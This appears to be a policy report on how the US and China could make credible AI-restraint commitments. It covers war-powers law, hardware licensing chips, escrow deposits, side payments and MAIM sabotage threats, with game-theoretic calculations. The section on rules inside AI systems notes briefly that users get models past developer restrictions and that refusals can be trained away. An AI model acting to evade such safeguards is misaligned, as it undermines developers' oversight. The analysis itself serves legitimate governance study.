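| Automatic expiry or penalties | Governments willing to apply the agreed rule | Any government that refuses to apply it | As soon as the parties sign |

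### Domestic law

Congress could restrain a president quickly, but existing American law leaves wide gaps. Presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without Congress's prior approval. Patell and Guest suggest a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation. Its wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it would not have covered an hour-long automated cyberattack. Presidents can also order covert action and tell only eight congressional leaders. Patell and Guest list three bills to reform war powers, none of which passed.

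More openness about secret weapons could backfire. Patell and Guest propose that the Pentagon stop withholding details of its most secret programmes from most of Congress when those programmes involve AI weapons. The rule is meant to reassure a rival, but they acknowledge that announcing it might alarm the rival by suggesting that such weapons were close.

Law is better suited to a promise not to build. If Congress could find the votes, a statute could ban training runs above an agreed size and make company executives criminally liable, and a new president could not repeal it alone. With enough votes, Congress can also try to protect a treaty from the next president. In December 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing the United States from NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a new act of Congress, although a president might challenge that rule in court.

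China has no comparable check. In 2018 its legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2, and no Chinese court can overrule the Communist Party. Washington would therefore trust a Chinese statute much less than Beijing could trust an American one, and would probably want a physical guarantee instead.

### Rules inside AI systems

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer wants an AI system to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, so that the system would refuse to help dominate them. The rule would be easy to write but hard to rely on. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a full copy of a model can cheaply train the refusals away. To rely on the published rule, a rival would also have to know that it governed every copy, including those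 the armed forces used.

An obedient system could also do harm indirectly, by helping with ordinary research that later produced a weapon or by helping build a successor without the rule. To prevent the second, each system would have to insist on passing the rule to the next. Patell and Guest warn that this could make mistakes in an AI system's goals permanent, because engineers rely on being able to change those goals.

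For a promise not to build superintelligence, the equivalent rule would bar AI systems from helping with forbidden AI research. This could slow a secret project that relied on commercial models, but a government could remove the rule from its own copies.

More advanced AI might make firmer promises possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses automated armies that could verifiably obey a treaty, and "treaty bots" that could enforce an agreement between two countries. These would help with a promise about how AI is used, but they would come too late for a pause, which would have to begin before such systems existed.

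### Limits built into chips and weapons

Hardware could enforce a limit even after a government had changed its mind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a chip that stops working unless thousands of tiny circuits on it receive a new cryptographic licence from time to time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adapts the idea for rival governments. The chips would accept new rules only if all the governments, or a large majority, had signed them. If the United States and China both had to sign, neither could lift a training limit on its own.

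If the two sides distrusted each other's engineers, each could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock unless both processors produced the same output. Aarne and Petrie give a rise in the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost as an example of a tolerable increase.

These chips work better for a promise not to build a system than for a promise about how to use one. A chip can count the operations it performs, but it can't easily detect whether a calculation will help someone design a vaccine or a weapon.

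A determined government could still cheat. Ansari expects that a state with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips, but not thousands of them, and sees tampering during manufacture as the greater danger. Aarne and Petrie would guard against it by taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a government corrupted the 13,000 chips needed today for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If more efficient training reduced the number needed to 1,300, the chance would fall to 73%, and with 130 it would fall to 12%.

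Time is the main obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the features would take another four years to become widespread. Governments would also have to register or retire the millions of ordinary chips already in use. A country that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by going back to ordinary ones, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges, though its rivals would have some time to react.

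Patell and Guest extend the idea to weapons. An "active shield" would be a weapon that could fire only after an enemy had attacked. Its sensors would have to detect an attack reliably even if one side was trying to fool them. Such weapons would also have to make up most of the arsenal, or the rival would still fear the rest. A missile that disabled itself over a particular country would be more practical, because it would only need to detect its own location. No great power seems likely to accept either kind of weapon soon.

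### How large a deposit would have to be

In an escrow, a third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps a promise. *Smart treaties* (Lehmann 2025) gives two precedents. Iran deposited about $4 billion (in 2024 dollars) under the 1981 accords that freed the American hostages in Tehran. Libya put about $4.6 billion in a Swiss bank in 2003 to end sanctions over the bombing of Pan Am flight 103. Both deposits settled claims about the past, whereas an AI deposit would have to cover a future violation that its owner would probably deny.

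Adding an escrow to Gan's example shows how large the deposit would need to be. Joint restraint is worth 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 3.2, or 0.7 more. A cheater caught in time gets 1.0 and would also lose its deposit D. If q is the probability of timely discovery, an attempted breakout is worth an average of 3.2(1 − q) + (1.0 − D)q. Restraint is at least as good when D is at least 0.7/q − 2.2.

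| Chance of timely discovery | Deposit needed if the cheater loses it only when caught in time | Deposit needed if the cheater always loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.8 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.04 |

With a 10% chance of discovery, the deposit must be nearly seven times the gain from reneging. If that gain were $700 billion, the deposit would be $4.8 trillion, about a thousand times Libya's and more than China's foreign-exchange reserves. With a 30% chance of discovery, $133 billion would be enough.

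The last column assumes that even a successful cheater would lose its deposit and still care about the loss. Patell and Guest doubt both assumptions. A dominant country might take its assets back by force, or become so rich that it didn't miss them. As a partial remedy, the custodian could destroy the assets at the first sign of a violation. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

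The risk of false accusations would increase the deposit needed. If an honest government had a 5% chance of losing its deposit through a false accusation, the deposit needed at a 10% chance of discovery would double to 9.6, because a government could keep its promise and still lose the money.

A moderate deposit could still be very useful alongside inspections. With 1.3 at stake, a 20% chance of timely discovery, rather than 32%, would be enough to deter cheating. The two governments would need a response window of about 4.0 months rather than 6.89, and cooperation would last until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring has the same effect in Gan's example. These escrow figures are new calculations from Gan's illustrative payoffs, and they ignore the interest the deposit's owner would lose.

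Someone would still have to decide whether a violation had occurred. Lehmann examines proposals to replace the custodian with a program on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that cryptocurrencies use. Such a program can pay out only money it already holds, and it can respond to a violation only if somebody reports it. The parties would therefore still need a judge they both trusted. Their deposit would also be in a currency whose value could collapse.

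### Chips abroad and shared facilities

It is also hard to decide when a government should get its deposit back. If the date is fixed, a government can wait until it has the deposit back and then cheat. Patell and Guest's most practical answer is to deposit chips instead of money. America could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely for as long as the promise lasted. If it broke the promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

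Keeping a country's chips abroad would also strengthen its promise not to build superintelligence. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a departing member could refuse to surrender its chip clusters because they would be on its own soil. If the chips were abroad, it would have to take them from the host country.

The host would need to be independent of both sides. It would also need to be able to defend the site, because a country with computing power abroad could lose it in a war it had no part in. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026.

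Rivals could also share facilities. Aarne and Petrie consider a joint international project that would do all the most advanced AI development, though they call this a very large political demand. A less ambitious option is a mutual veto, in which each bloc could switch off much of the other's computing power by withholding licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect governments to use the veto often. Its main purpose would be to give the country that is behind some leverage when it asks the leader to slow down or share technology.

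The ABM Treaty shows that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable to each other, but also that the stronger side may later want to end the arrangement. Mazarr wants America to make its AI infrastructure less vulnerable by dispersing, concealing and hardening it. That would make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would also make it harder for rivals to retaliate if America broke a promise, which could make the promise less believable.

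### Penalties that return by themselves

Governments often hesitate to punish a violation, so negotiators can make the penalty automatic. The Iran nuclear deal did this through a "snapback". If a participant complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

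Britain, France and Germany used the snapback in August 2025, and by their account the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as legally void. The rule kept Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions' return, but it could not make them enforce the sanctions. The United States had tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because Washington had already left the deal.

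An AI agreement would need penalties that each side could apply alone. For example, China might receive advanced chips in monthly shipments that would stop unless American inspectors confirmed that its declared sites complied with the agreement. If America shut out Chinese inspectors, China's obligation to pause could lapse after a fixed number of days.

Expiry dates can also reduce the problem of changing leaders. If a pause ended after a year unless both governments renewed it, each would need to trust only the other's current leaders. But each renewal would give the side that had gained more a chance to demand better terms or leave.

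Patell and Guest also consider penalties that no person could stop, such as a switch that would cut the power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. An enemy might fake evidence of a strike to disarm America, so the more severe the penalty, the less willing any government would be to let a machine impose it.

### Can partial reassurance be enough?

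Patell and Guest expect partial reassurance to work because real rivals are unsure whether America will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. A rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to last until the rival catches up.

Using the earlier numbers, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 10% chance of domination. Suppose it puts the chance of a decisive American advantage at 30%, and the chance that America would abuse one at 50%. The risk of domination is then 15%, so it attacks. If several modest measures cut its estimate of abuse to 30%, the risk falls to 9% and it holds off. If it were certain that America would gain the advantage, the same measures would have to cut its estimate of abuse to 10% to prevent an attack.

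This reassurance may not last. If AI progress raised the chance of a decisive advantage from 30% to 60%, the risk would double to 18% and the rival would attack after all. Partial reassurance would last longer if progress were slow and uneven, as Mazarr expects, but a sudden breakthrough would undermine it when it mattered most.

Modest promises may also be most likely to suffice when the rival would not have attacked anyway. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the American programme, the rival would tolerate a 20% risk of domination, so it would not attack even without a promise. Mazarr doubts that either country could destroy the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. If he is right, fear alone is unlikely to cause a war, and observers could wrongly credit modest promises with keeping the peace.

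Partial reassurance is less likely to stop a race than to prevent an attack. A government gives up far less by racing than by starting a war, so a rival reassured enough not to attack may still build superintelligence out of fear. To hold off, it would need to see that America was actually holding back, and modest promises about how America would use its power could not show that.

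## Side payments: paying a rival to hold back

A rival that feels safe from attack may still think it would lose too much by holding back. The other side can then offer a side payment, something of value given to a party so that it joins or keeps an agreement. A payment only moves value from one country to the other, so it can't make both prefer a deal that leaves them worse off in total than a race would. It helps when both gain from restraint but one gains too little to sign, or signs and is soon tempted to cheat.

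### When the leader expects to win more

In Gan's main example, each country expects half of the strategic control, and cooperation can last until month 18.9 of the pause. If the leader expects 55%, cooperation lasts only until month 10.8, and at 60% it ends at month 2.9.

The follower has the weaker incentive to hold back. With 40% of the control, it has 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 at stake. Joint restraint is worth (1 − 0.10) × 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.14 to it, and a joint race is worth (1 − 0.40) × 2.6 − 0.8 = 0.76. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2, because the follower would win everything. Restraint is therefore worth 1.38 more than a race to the follower, compared with 2.86 − 1.24 = 1.62 more to the leader.

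Gan's critical window, the shortest response window at which adequate monitoring is still worth its cost, was 6.89 months with equal shares. For the follower it is now 27 × ln(2.44 ÷ 1.38) ÷ 1.38, or 11.15 months, where 27 is the cost of monitoring, 2.44 is what a successful breakout adds to the value of a race, and the final 1.38 is the smaller of the two countries' gains from restraint. The follower needs 12 months to catch up when the pause starts, but that time falls below 11.15 months within three months.

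### How much the leader could pay

Gan's model has no payments, so this report adds one. Suppose the leader pays the follower an amount *s*, but only while both comply. The follower's gain from restraint rises to 1.38 + *s* and the leader's falls to 1.62 − *s*. Breakout and racing are worth the same as before, because the payment stops in both cases. The follower's critical window is then 27 × ln(2.44 ÷ (1.38 + *s*)) divided by the smaller gain. The leader's window has the same formula, but with 1.96 ÷ (1.62 − *s*) inside the logarithm. It has to stay below the 12 months that Gan allows for answering a breakout by the leader.

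| Payment | Follower's gain | Leader's gain | Window needed to deter the follower (months) | Window needed to deter the leader (months) | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38 | 1.62 | 11.15 | 3.7 | Month 2.9 |
| 0.12 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 8.8 | 4.8 | About month 11 |
| 0.40 | 1.78 | 1.22 | 7.0 | 10.5 | About month 18 |
| 0.50 | 1.88 | 1.12 | 6.3 | 13.5 | Never starts |

A payment of 0.12, only 3% of the value of full control, adds about eight months. It also leaves the leader slightly better off. A follower that receives the payment needs less monitoring, so each country's monitoring cost at the start falls from 1.28 to 1.09, a saving larger than the payment.

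At a payment of 0.50, the leader has given away so much that it, rather than the rival, is tempted to break out. The most it can pay is about 0.45, which keeps the agreement going until about month 20, the longest any payment can achieve in this example.

Two of the assumptions are generous. If the follower's time to respond to a breakout by the leader also shrinks as computing power grows, a payment of 0.40 sustains the deal only until about month 3. The best payment is then around 0.22, which sustains the deal until about month 14.

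The table also assumes that a secret cheater collects nothing. If the follower kept receiving the money until it was caught, a payment of 0.40 would last until about month 6 and a payment of 0.12 until about month 8. The leader should therefore withhold each payment until the end of a review period, when a successful breakout would probably be obvious.

### Why chips are a poor currency

According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), China has asked for looser controls on chips and chipmaking equipment more consistently than for anything else. But giving China more chips would leave America less time to respond to cheating, because the slow last stretch of catching up depends on China's own research, which the chips would speed up.

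Gan shows the effect by making the follower less dependent on copying and better at its own research, with equal stakes and the same six-month lag.

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 | Never starts |
| 100% | 4.4 | Never starts |

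A shipment of chips would add to the follower's research without reducing its copying. In the model, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a shipment that doubled the follower's computing power would shorten the response window as much as six more months of waiting. If the leader paid the 0.40 in chips, cooperation would last until about month 12 instead of month 18 if they doubled the follower's computing power, and until about month 6 if they quadrupled it.

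Even these dates are optimistic, because the follower keeps the chips after it is caught cheating. The payment therefore gives it an incentive to sign the agreement but not to comply with it.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares a future in which Trump makes deals over chips with one in which Washington tightens and enforces controls. If China's own chip production grows slowly, the United States would have 5 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2030 with the deals and 17 times as much with strict controls. If Chinese production grows quickly, the figures are 3 and 5. Under Gan's rule, the deals would therefore shorten an agreement by about 11 months in the first case and about 4 in the second.

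Much of the extra computing power in Rhodium Group's deal-making scenario, however, would be rented from American cloud companies. Rented computing is a much better side payment than chips, because the leader can switch it off after a violation and inspectors can ask what it is running. An agreement that let Chinese companies rent American machines for ordinary commercial work could benefit them without giving China a stock of chips for a secret project, although it would also free the companies' own chips for other uses.

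American supporters of tight controls would object to selling even that. As Rhodium Group describes their case, the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down at the same time, so the controls make American restraint possible. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others reply that controls push China to make its own chips sooner. Both sides could be partly right, in which case chips will lose value as a side payment every year.

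### Other things a leader could offer

| Payment | Can the leader stop it after a violation? | Effect on the time left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff relief | Yes, quickly | Little |
| Chips sold outright | Only future deliveries | Shortens it |
| Rented computing | Yes, if its own companies run the machines | Small if inspectors can check the work |
| Access to leading models | Yes, but the follower keeps what it has learned | Shortens it if the follower can copy the models |
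| Shares in a joint project | Yes, by freezing or seizing them | Depends on what the partners learn |
| Safety techniques | No | Little, unless they also make models more capable |
| Guarantees on unrelated disputes | Yes, at a political price | None directly |

Tariff relief makes a good side payment because it is worth money to the follower every month, the leader can end it at any time, and it doesn't help anyone train a model.

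Safety techniques are attractive to offer because the leader loses very little by giving them away. If matched safety research made joint restraint a third safer, as in Gan's simulation, cooperation with a 60–40 split of control and no payment would last until about month 9 instead of month 2.9. Adding a payment of 0.12 would extend it to about month 17, nearly as long as a payment of 0.40 would without the safety research.

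But Gan assumes that the extra safety disappears if either country breaks out. If the follower could use the same techniques to make a lone race a third safer too, breaking out would become more tempting and cooperation would end after about one month. Methods for running existing models safely are therefore better gifts than methods for training much stronger ones more safely.

Beijing might value guarantees on unrelated disputes more than anything else in the table. Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and a package worth more than $14 billion was still waiting for White House approval in September, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). But Taiwan would bear much of the harm from such a concession without having agreed to it. Every later quarrel over the island would also threaten the AI agreement, so the trade is a poor one if the agreement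 needs to survive quarrels.

### What was on the table in 2026

The two governments bargained over several of these items in 2026, but neither has published any term that makes them depend on AI restraint.

The best-known item is the tariff cuts agreed around the September summit, which cover about $30 billion of goods each way. The American list has 77 categories, such as toys and small appliances, and the Chinese list has 1,619, including farm products, coal and medical devices. The governments promised only to "consider" these goods for lower tariffs, and set no rates or dates (Mondaq, *U.S.-China “30-for-30” Tariff Lists Are Out, But Rates And Timing Are Not*, 2026). China's commerce ministry was more definite, saying that over 90% of the products would get the standard rates that apply to most countries (Global News, *U.S., China to slash tariffs on goods worth US$30B after Trump-Xi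 meeting*). The joint Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), but the first accounts of the Shenzhen summit six days later still gave no starting date for the cuts.

These cuts are worth much less than $30 billion to either side. If the average tariff fell by ten percentage points, importers on each side would save about $3 billion a year. The lists cover roughly a quarter of American exports to China but about 7% of Chinese exports to America, at the pace of trade that Global News reports for 2026. China is the follower, so a payment of this kind would have to be considerably larger to affect its choices about superintelligence.

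Washington loosened its chip controls in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register text caps shipments of a chip to China at half of what its maker ships to US customers. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said in November that they had ordered few of them, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Nvidia said the same week that it had stopped selling the H200 to China, according to International Business Times Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

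Weak demand suggests that offering China the H200 would win little restraint. Market researchers expect foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Better chips might still tempt Beijing, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called them "the crown jewels of American technology" and said the trade negotiations did not cover them (The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28*).

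On 16 November, just before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its export controls. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It therefore restricts rented computing, which would be one of the safer side payments.

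The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent had pushed for the rule for months and that it strengthened his position before he discussed AI with He Lifeng. Of the trade measures, this rule was the most closely connected to the AI talks, and it was pressure rather than payment. Washington could in principle offer to relax the rule in exchange for inspections, but it has not said it would.

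China also has exports it can offer or withhold. It suspended its controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, as part of a trade truce that now runs until 10 January 2027. It separately suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America, and that suspension was due to end in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

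The truce shows that Washington will trade away an export control. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* lists that suspension beside tariff relief among the terms of the truce. In the September 2026 talks, however, the Americans excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the understanding on human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

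The January deadline would be a convenient time for the governments to try linking payment to restraint. They could, for instance, make one group of tariff cuts depend on each side declaring its largest data centres. The group should be small, so that a dispute over either trade or AI doesn't bring down the agreement on the other.

### Three deals that paid for restraint

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging case. China and India refused to join the 1987 agreement without help paying for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 governments created a Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if the two countries took part. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer countries have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

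The fund pays only the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals, and rich and developing countries have equal weight on the committee that approves projects. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC factories, in yearly instalments that depended on auditors confirming lower production. China shut nearly all the remaining plants in 2007. Some producers later cheated. Emissions of one CFC rose after 2012, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after scientists exposed the cheating and the Chinese authorities acted.

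The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so the payments don't fully explain its success. A fair price was easy to calculate because engineers can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody can audit what a government loses by giving up a chance at strategic control.

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 paid for a freeze on something closer to strategic power. North Korea shut down its plutonium programme at Yongbyon and admitted inspectors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two nuclear power reactors of a less dangerous type. The reactors had a target date of 2003 and would cost more than $4 billion, mostly paid by South Korea and Japan.

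Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress a few weeks after it was signed. Fuel often arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make bombs. The fuel deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

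The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, cost the United States roughly $400 million, and probably prevented dozens of bombs. But both sides had reason to feel cheated. The most valuable payment was due at the end, so North Korea had received little of it when the deal collapsed, and the freeze covered only one route to a weapon. An AI agreement that paid China to halt its declared training runs would have the same weakness if a secret project could advance through research on a few chips.

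Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept the launch codes. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in exchange for fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations. The exchange went in stages. In the first ten months, Ukraine sent at least 200 warheads and Russia delivered fuel containing 100 tonnes of uranium. In March 1994 the United States raised its promised aid to $700 million, half of it for dismantling weapons. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

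The material exchange worked because each side could stop if the other did. The promise to respect Ukraine's borders failed because it had to last long after Ukraine had handed over everything it was being paid for. A country that pauses AI development is in a better position than Ukraine was, because it can resume if the payments end. It would lose this advantage if the terms required it to surrender its chips or dismantle its chip factories. It should then demand payment as it gives them up, rather than accept a guarantee.

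### Extortion, lapsed payments and promised wealth

Paying a rival to hold back may encourage it and others to make more threats. Critics of the Agreed Framework called it a reward for blackmail. A follower also has an incentive to exaggerate how much payment it needs. In the 60–40 example, at the start of the pause, the follower would sign for nothing, but the leader would pay up to 0.45 to avoid a race, so the follower can bluff by demanding any amount up to that.

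A rival might even build more data centres to be paid for stopping. A United Nations scheme created a similar incentive when it awarded carbon credits to factories, mostly in China and India, for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas created in making a refrigerant. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destroying the gas that some plants apparently produced extra refrigerant to earn them, and the European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by basing payments on computing power that a country had declared before negotiations began, so that new data centres would earn nothing.

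The extortion argument is weaker when both sides are already racing for their own reasons, because China would not be building AI in order to be bribed. If the leader in the example refuses on principle to pay, it also loses an agreement that is worth more to it than the payment.

Payments may also stop because of a change of government, a vote in Congress or an unrelated quarrel. This risk matters more the longer the pause lasts. In the 60–40 example, the smallest payment that sustains the deal is zero at the start, about 0.04 in month 6, 0.14 in month 12 and 0.38 in month 18. A follower paid on this schedule would keep to the agreement in month 18 only because of the money, and would have the most reason to cheat when it could catch up fastest. Putting a year's payments in escrow would protect the follower from a sudden vote, and frequent instalments would limit what either side could lose.

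The most generous offer is a share of the wealth that superintelligence might create. The follower should doubt this promise, because the leader pays nothing now and may be too strong for anyone to make it pay by the time the wealth exists. Suppose the follower needs 0.40 to hold back and sees a 10% chance that the leader will keep its word. The promised share would have to be worth 4.0, the entire value of strategic control. Even at a 50% chance, it would have to be worth 0.80.

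Shares in American AI companies or in a joint project would be somewhat more secure, because the follower would own them from the start. But Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022, so Beijing knows it could lose access to assets held abroad. The follower would have more reason to trust benefits that arrive during the pause, such as tariff relief or cheap use of existing models in its hospitals, because it could stop complying if the benefits stopped.

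## Threats of sabotage as a route to restraint

A government that expects to lose the race and doubts its rival's promises of payment can still influence that rival by threatening to disable any project that comes close to superintelligence. Such threats are the basis of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025.

### How the threat could produce restraint

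The argument starts from the premise that rivals have reason to see a superintelligence project as a threat to their survival, whether its makers keep control of the AI or lose it.

The next claim is that governments can stop a bid for dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that advanced AI depends on hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt. If governments have both the motive and the means to stop such a bid, and everyone knows it, nobody should dare to make one.

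The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how strongly retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike. If D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least (1 − π)D ÷ π, ignoring the cost of the strike itself. With a one-in-ten chance of success, that is nine times the damage. A country that has already lost an AI race may be unable to retaliate, so under MAIM it has to act before its rival wins. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

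Proponents of threatening sabotage recommend that governments discuss which projects would provoke a response, allow inspections, and try mild measures before severe ones rather than attack at the first suspicion. They also want governments to leave their own AI projects unfortified, so that each side stays vulnerable to the other. They hope this would delay superintelligence for some years, until governments have a more reliable way to check on each other.

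### Would a government carry out the threat?

Many critics doubt that threats of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that such threats can themselves be deterred. In 2018, for example, the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing, and add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk war, as Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

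Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, so they would need little persuading. They also expect attitudes to change, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

In Gan's worked example, Country A breaks out of a pause, and Country B finds out too late to catch up by restarting its own programme. If Country B does nothing, its payoff is 0.6 and Country A's is 3.2. If Country B successfully sabotages the project, both return to joint restraint, which is worth 2.5 to Country B but only 1.9 to Country A, because Country A has already paid for the project. If the sabotage fails, the payoffs are the same as if Country B had done nothing. Whether or not the sabotage works, it may start a war that leaves both with nothing.

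| Chance that sabotage works | Risk of war needed to deter Country A | Highest risk of war Country B would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 39% |
| 40% | 7% | 56% |
| 60% | None | 66% |
| 80% | None | 72% |

The threat is believable in every row, because a country that expects its rival to dominate it has little to lose. For the same reason, it might accept a very high risk of war.

The result changes if Country B doubts that superintelligence would be decisive. Suppose it sees only a 10% chance that the breakout will bring dominance, and otherwise expects the 2.5 it had before. With a 40% chance of successful sabotage, it would then accept at most a 3% risk of war, less than the 7% needed to deter Country A. These figures are new calculations from Gan's illustrative values. They suggest that much of the dispute over whether the threat is believable is about how much governments fear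 superintelligence.

Sabotage might also only slow a project down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that players representing the United States and China in tabletop exercises have often sabotaged each other's projects while continuing their own. Delay alone is a weak deterrent against a country that hopes to dominate the world. Abecassis therefore expects the threatening country to need broader punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would make escalation much more likely.

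Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid an attack. This is a reasonable argument that threats could make a race slower or safer, but it doesn't show that they would lead to mutual restraint.

### Could rivals see the danger in time?

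A government can only stop a project it knows about. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that counting chips and data centres can miss better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because the company had needed much less computing power than they expected. Progress may also come in bursts, or from many laboratories at once. A country that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information about its progress.

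Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a war, but say any race for superintelligence has this problem. Without agreed rules, governments would still spy on each other and might still attack by mistake. This is a fair reply to those who blame MAIM for the danger, but it doesn't show that the threats would work. In Gan's example, even sabotage that was certain to succeed and could not start a war would deter a breakout only if the chance of discovering the breakout was at least 54%. A threat to restart development would need only a 32% chance of timely discovery, because a joint race is worse for the cheater than losing its project.

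Abecassis also finds the original proposal circular. Its threats are supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threats. A government could avoid part of this problem by threatening to act against large undeclared sites, which satellites can often find, but it would still not know what was happening inside the declared ones.

### Where is the line?

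Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one clear trigger, which they call an intelligence recursion. Many AI systems would design the next generation without human help, and the new systems would then do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, this process would take months or years to reach superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. Abecassis fears it could be too fast for that, and thinks waiting for this trigger leaves almost no room for error.

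A country could also approach the threshold for sabotage in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. This problem has become more serious since 2025. METR found that AI systems are already speeding up Anthropic's research, so automation is well under way, though people still direct the research. A government that waited for full automation might act too late, while one that treated partial automation as a trigger would have to threaten every leading laboratory now.

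Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how severe the attack would have to be. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but the risk probably makes it more cautious.

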